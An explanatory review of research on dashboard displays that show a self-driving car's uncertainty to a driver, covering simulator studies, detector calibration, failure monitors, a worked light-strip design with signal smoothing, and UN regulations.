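The 2018 sorting experiment supports only the choice of hue. The gaze study can't justify the other three properties, because the Guardian Angel always changed all four together. Since people showed no detectable response, it is unclear whether one property failed or all four were ineffective beside a film. Movement might have cancelled out a benefit of hue by drawing people's eyes towards the film.

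The paper also reports no ratings of how uncertain the car seemed at each level. People learned what the bars meant during a practice drive, so they probably understood them, and the results are not evidence that people misread a green-to-red scale. The results don't support choosing that scale either, because no group saw other colours.

An experimenter could start by comparing the full design of the bars with four versions that each keep one property constant. If people rated the car as equally uncertain whether or not the bars moved, for example, a designer could leave out the movement. Ratings would be a better first measure than gaze, because even the full display had no measurable effect on gaze, and the effect of a single property would be even harder to detect.

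### From the projection screen to a car

Nobody had to take over during the drive, so the study can't show whether interruptions make takeovers faster or safer. More glances at the road should help, as they seem to have done with the heartbeat display, but a glance prompted by a message may be shorter or less thorough than one prompted by worry about the car. Gerber and colleagues call for takeover tests for this reason.

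The film and the road were on the same screen, at the same distance from the viewer, so the eye tracker couldn't distinguish watching the film from looking through it at the car in front. This affects the totals for every group and makes the periods of interruption especially hard to interpret. The people recorded as looking at the "check environment" message for about 25 seconds may have been following it by looking at the road behind it. In a real head-up display, the image usually appears at a different distance from much of the road scene, so drivers have to refocus when switching between them.

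The simulator also didn't move, apart from vibrations under the seat. In a real car, people watching a film can still feel braking and lane changes, and sudden braking may make them look up even without a display. The baseline group might therefore watch the road more in real traffic. Real danger could also make them watch it more, although people may stop feeling that danger after months of safe rides.

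Much of the route was also unlike the roads where UN Regulation 157 allows a car to drive itself. City traffic made the uncertainty signal rise and fall with junctions, lights and merges, whereas fog on a motorway may build up over several minutes. Drivers can more easily dismiss bars that change constantly as decoration than bars that turn yellow after an hour of green. The Guardian Angel would have a better chance of working on a motorway drive with a long calm period and a single slow rise in uncertainty. Such a drive would also show whether drivers keep the habit of looking up when the interruptions are an hour apart.

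## Building a display of the car's confidence

In the simulator experiments, the researchers decided how uncertain the car was. Kunze and colleagues tied the heartbeat in their display to the thickness of the fog, and Gerber and colleagues used experts' ratings. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, using the same sensors and software whose reliability is in doubt. Engineers have several ways of doing this, but the estimates tend to get worse in unfamiliar conditions, when a driver most needs them.

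### Where the value could come from

One source of confidence data is the object detector, the software that finds vehicles and pedestrians in the camera image. It gives each object a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the detector is calibrated, about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8, for example, are correct. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), detectors often become poorly calibrated in conditions that differ from their training data, and their scores can then be too high or too low.

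Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They sorted the detections into groups with similar scores and compared each group's average score with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

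ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of detections in group m, and N is the total. An error of 0.25 would mean that the scores were off by 25 percentage points on average, which is more than one step on a five-step bar. YOLO detectors had the smallest error of those tested. Carmakers also train on bad weather, so their detectors probably work better in it, but every car will eventually encounter something that wasn't in its training data.

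Even perfectly calibrated scores leave out the objects the detector misses, because a missed object has no score. Suppose a car detects three vehicles in clear air and scores them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, an average of 0.78. In fog, the detector misses the third vehicle, which is farthest away, and the other two scores fall to 0.90 and 0.85. The average rises to 0.88, so a display based on it would show more confidence in fog than in clear air.

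Missing an object is a common detector error. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that failed on unfamiliar images mainly by missing objects. It also describes an experiment in which a correction made the confidence scores more accurate in fog, although the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. That is encouraging for an uncertainty display, which needs accurate scores more than high ones. But in both cases the researchers tuned their detectors on familiar data, so the tuning can't guarantee how many objects a detector will miss in new conditions.

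Engineers can also build a separate monitor that predicts when the driving software will fail. Such a monitor can use the camera image, the software's internal activity or its final output (*LFA*, 2026). In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared monitors that use internal activity with monitors that use final output, for software that plans a car's path. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the car's recorded path.

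Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. A monitor using the planner's internal activity scored 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal activity to the second monitor brought no clear gain. A carmaker might therefore get a useful warning without looking inside the planner.

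A high score on this measure shows only that the monitor ranks moments by risk in roughly the right order. The score would be the same if the monitor rated every moment twice as risky as it is. The right order may be enough for a display with three levels, provided the carmaker checks how often trouble followed each level on real drives. A display that shows a percentage also needs the risk estimates themselves to be accurate.

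*Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019) suggests measuring uncertainty by the spread of a sensor's signal or by disagreement between sensors. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) deals with worn or failed parts, which can make a car handle badly even when its cameras work well. Kuhn and colleagues, cited by Advani and colleagues, used the vehicle's state and the number of objects it had detected to predict when test drivers would have to take over, which is closest to what a driver watching a film wants to know.

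Someone then has to combine these values. The driver is needed if any one function fails, so an average would understate the risk. If the chance of failure is 10% for braking, 10% for planning and 90% for steering, the average is 37%. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 92%.

### What a wrong value does to a driver

If a display shows low uncertainty just before a failure, a driver who understands it and acts on it is worse off than one who ignores it, because the low reading leads them to keep watching a film, for example. Making a display easier to read therefore increases both the benefit of a correct reading and the harm of a wrong one.

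A few small experiments have varied the accuracy of the display. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, a simulator study by Lee and Pitts, 20 drivers made more correct takeover decisions and trusted the car more when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability.

In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) tested 34 people on a 32-minute motorway drive. The drive had 16 stretches where the car might drift out of its lane, and a notice warned drivers to be especially vigilant. When a failure followed every notice, fewer drivers responded late. When no failure followed many of the notices and drivers couldn't see why the car might drift, they were least likely to take over in advance, and some responded later. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect.

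Drivers in the study judged the notices useful and acceptable regardless of how often the notices were right. A carmaker that relies on customer ratings might therefore never discover that its display is inaccurate.

False alarms are hard to avoid because trouble is rare. Suppose trouble occurs in one minute out of every 200, and a monitor flags 90% of those minutes and 5% of the others. In 2,000 minutes of driving, it will flag nine of the ten minutes with trouble and about 100 without, so only one warning in twelve is followed by trouble. The display is accurate if the warning means "an 8% chance of trouble", but a driver who sees most amber lights lead to nothing may learn to ignore them.

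The way a car's assistant gives information may also affect how drivers respond to its errors. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) tested a talking assistant in a Level 3 car. When drivers had to ask for information, they complied with fewer takeover requests if the assistant was right 67% of the time than if it was always right. When it volunteered what was happening and why, its accuracy made no such difference. That could be dangerous because people should rely less on an assistant that is wrong a third of the time, though ignoring a takeover request is worse than relying on the assistant too much.

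Hiding a doubtful value may not be safer than showing it. Driessen gave drivers a belt that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching. When the system couldn't determine which lane the vehicle was in, one version swept the vibration across both lanes, and another gave no signal until the lane was clear from the data. Drivers performed better with the sweeping version. They were doing the steering themselves, so the result applies only loosely to someone watching a film.

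### Three days of visible mistakes

Designers could also show people what the software detects, including its mistakes, instead of a confidence value. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, tried this with 50 people in the United States. Participants watched an eight-minute video of real traffic in the German city of Ulm every morning and evening for three days. Software had coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red and traffic signs yellow, and icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether they were likely to cross.

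Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3. Mental workload didn't change significantly.

Half the participants also wrote comments, many of them less favourable. Ten of the 25 complained about errors, such as a statue marked as a person or people missed at a bus stop. Nine found the graphics cluttered or distracting. The icons sometimes changed so fast that viewers couldn't tell what the software was predicting, and one person reported headaches. In the final ranking, people liked the vehicle colouring best, which Jansen and colleagues attribute to its consistency.

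The ratings don't establish Jansen and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the uncertainty helped people form realistic expectations. The same software processed all the videos, so the half-point rise in trust is better calibration only if people had trusted it too little at first. Nobody watched the rides without the graphics, and the rise could have come simply from watching 48 minutes of driving without an accident. Jansen and colleagues mention a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed stable over five days without an uncertainty display, but that study differed in too many ways to serve as a control group.

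Each colour stood for a type of object, so the study also doesn't show that hue communicates uncertainty. Viewers had to notice the mistakes themselves, which took constant attention. Jansen and colleagues assumed a Level 4 or 5 car, whose passengers never have to take over. A Level 3 driver watching a film couldn't inspect the labels on every pedestrian and would need the car to condense them into one signal.

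### Bars, percentages and batteries

That signal could be a graphic or a number. Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020), in *Does a Confidence Level … Improve the Subjective Evaluation of an Automation HMI?*, studied a related problem in Munich with a simulated Level 3 car that displayed how many minutes of automated driving remained. They wanted to show drivers how reliable that estimate was. Its reliability differs slightly from automation uncertainty, since a car may handle the present road easily even if it can't predict when a traffic jam ahead will clear.

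They first showed five people four designs without explaining them. Four of the five thought a vertical coloured bar showed the remaining time, and most made the same mistake with a ring-shaped bar. People had trouble interpreting the middle level in every design. A percentage in steps of five seemed unrealistically precise. The vertical bar and the percentage tied for first, and everyone ranked a smiley last.

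For the main experiment, Hecht and colleagues chose horizontal bars like a phone's signal symbol, with a text label. They dropped the traffic-light colours because red and yellow would make an uncertain time estimate look dangerous. Thirty-two people drove once with the symbol and once without it while using a phone or tablet. The symbol had no significant effect on trust, acceptance, usability or frustration, and 21 people preferred the car without it.

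Participants had little reason to value the symbol, because the estimate changed by only two or three minutes at a time and nothing depended on finishing a video or game. Half of them didn't notice every change, but inattention probably doesn't explain the poor result. Only three of the 16 who said they had noticed every change preferred the symbol, compared with eight of the others.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, chose a percentage for a screen on the front of a driverless car. They rejected a bar after deciding in an internal discussion that pedestrians would find it ambiguous without reference points, but they didn't test the two against each other. In virtual reality, 26 people faced an approaching car. In some trials it braked steadily and showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%. In others it had no such message. Instead it slowed down,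 sped up again and then stopped, gently to signal high confidence and more abruptly to signal low confidence. People found the screen clearer than the changes of speed and felt safer with it.

Four of the 26 still thought the percentage was the car's battery level, and people in Munich had mistaken a bar for the time remaining. A bar or a percentage can represent many things on a dashboard, so a label is probably more important than the choice between them. A label that states the consequence, such as "may need you soon", would also spare the driver from working out what confidence means.

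Another problem with percentages is that people judge them by their own standards. One of Luo's participants wouldn't feel secure crossing at 95%. Whether 95% is good for a car depends on the period it covers. If a car has a 95% chance of getting through each minute without help, and the minutes are independent, its chance of getting through an hour is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the 95% covers the whole hour, the driver probably won't have to help at all in that time.

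*Can you rely on me?* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2022) comes closest to a direct comparison for drivers. In this simulator study with 49 people, the car showed how sure it was about a pedestrian's behaviour. According to Jansen and colleagues, both bars and percentages lowered trust and lengthened the interaction compared with showing no confidence, so the result doesn't favour either format. A few labelled levels seem safer for a driver, mainly because current confidence estimates don't justify the precision of a percentage.

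### One design worked through

An illustrative, untested design is a strip of light for a dark dashboard, placed beside the film screen and labelled "may need you soon". The car rates its uncertainty from 0 to 1.

| Uncertainty | Hue | Brightness, as a share of the maximum | Lit length | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | White | 5% | One fifth | None |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | Amber | 11% | Half | None |
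| 0.70 and above | Red | 21% | Whole strip | Slow pulse |

The strip's length and brightness change along with its hue, so that drivers who confuse red with green can still read it. The strip starts at white instead of green, changes in clear steps, and interrupts the driver with a pulse only at the highest level.

The boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70 are arbitrary. Tijerina and colleagues describe setting such a threshold as a policy decision that depends on the advantages and disadvantages of keeping the automation on. A lower boundary for red would catch more failures but cause more false alarms. A carmaker could choose this boundary by using recorded drives to count how often the car had to hand over control after each level.

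### Flicker against delay

The raw value will jump about as objects appear and disappear from the camera image. If it hovers around 0.70, the strip will flip between amber and red, much like the icons that annoyed Jansen's participants. The usual remedy is to smooth the signal. At each sample, the car takes a tenth of the new value and nine tenths of the previous smoothed value:

s(t) = 0.1u(t) + 0.9s(t−1)

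Here u is the raw uncertainty and s is the smoothed uncertainty that controls the strip. The car takes ten samples a second. A single false reading of 0.8 after a calm period at 0.2 raises s only to 0.26, so the strip stays white.

The cost is a delay when the change is real. If uncertainty jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there, the smoothed value after n samples is

s(n) = 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ

After 17 samples it is 0.6999, just short of the red boundary, and after 18 it is 0.71. The strip therefore turns red 1.8 seconds after the jump. In that time, a car at 130 km/h travels 65 metres.

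Giving the new value more weight shortens the delay but lets more flicker through. The last column applies if the errors in successive samples are random and independent.

| Weight on the new value | Delay before red | Random variation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 s | 16% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 s | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 s | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 s | 58% |

The delay also depends on the size of the jump. With a weight of 0.1, a rise from 0.2 to 0.72 takes 3.1 seconds to turn the strip red, although the raw value crosses the boundary immediately.

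But when uncertainty falls back from 0.8 to 0.2, the strip stops being red after 0.2 seconds, because the 0.70 boundary is much closer to 0.8 than to 0.2. A designer would normally want the reverse, with a quick warning and a slow all-clear. One solution is a lower boundary for leaving red than for entering it. If the strip stays red until the smoothed value drops below 0.55, the red turns off after 0.6 seconds, and a value hovering around 0.70 no longer makes the strip switch back and forth. The designer could also give new values more weight when uncertainty is rising than when it is falling. But the smoothed value would then follow the peaks of the raw signal, so the strip would show more uncertainty than the car had estimated.

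If gathering fog makes uncertainty climb steadily over two minutes, the smoothed value lags by about 0.9 seconds, which a driver watching a film wouldn't notice. The delay matters when a problem is sudden, such as a sensor failing, so the car should trigger takeover requests from the unsmoothed signals and use smoothing only for the strip.

Smoothing removes random errors but can't correct a consistent one. If the software consistently and wrongly rates thick fog at 0.3, the strip will show a steady white light.

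### What cars on sale show

No car on sale is known to show its driver a graded level of confidence. The displays carmakers have publicly described show states such as available, active and take over. For example, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system launched in Germany in 2022, used white, turquoise and red lights on the steering wheel for those three states. Carmakers can change their screens through software updates, so there may be an exception.

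The closest thing to a display of uncertainty is the picture of surrounding traffic on some cars' screens. Luo and colleagues mention that Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Waymo's driverless taxis show whether the car has recognised an object, such as a dog or a deer, or can only display it as an ambiguous white dot. The dot shows that the car is unsure about the object, but not whether the car can cope with it or how likely the car is to need the driver.

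UN rules require cars to show which state the system is in, but they don't require a scale between "active" and "take over". Besides the signals for those two states, Regulation No. 157 requires signals that the system has failed, or that the car is carrying out an emergency manoeuvre or stopping by itself. Regulation No. 171, which has been in force since 2024 and covers Level 2 systems, requires the car to show the system's status and to warn drivers who stop paying attention.

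A carmaker could presumably add such a scale as long as it didn't obscure the required signals. But at Level 2, a calm light could work against the warnings in Regulation No. 171 by encouraging drivers to look away from the road. A Level 2 version might work better if it stayed dark until uncertainty rose.
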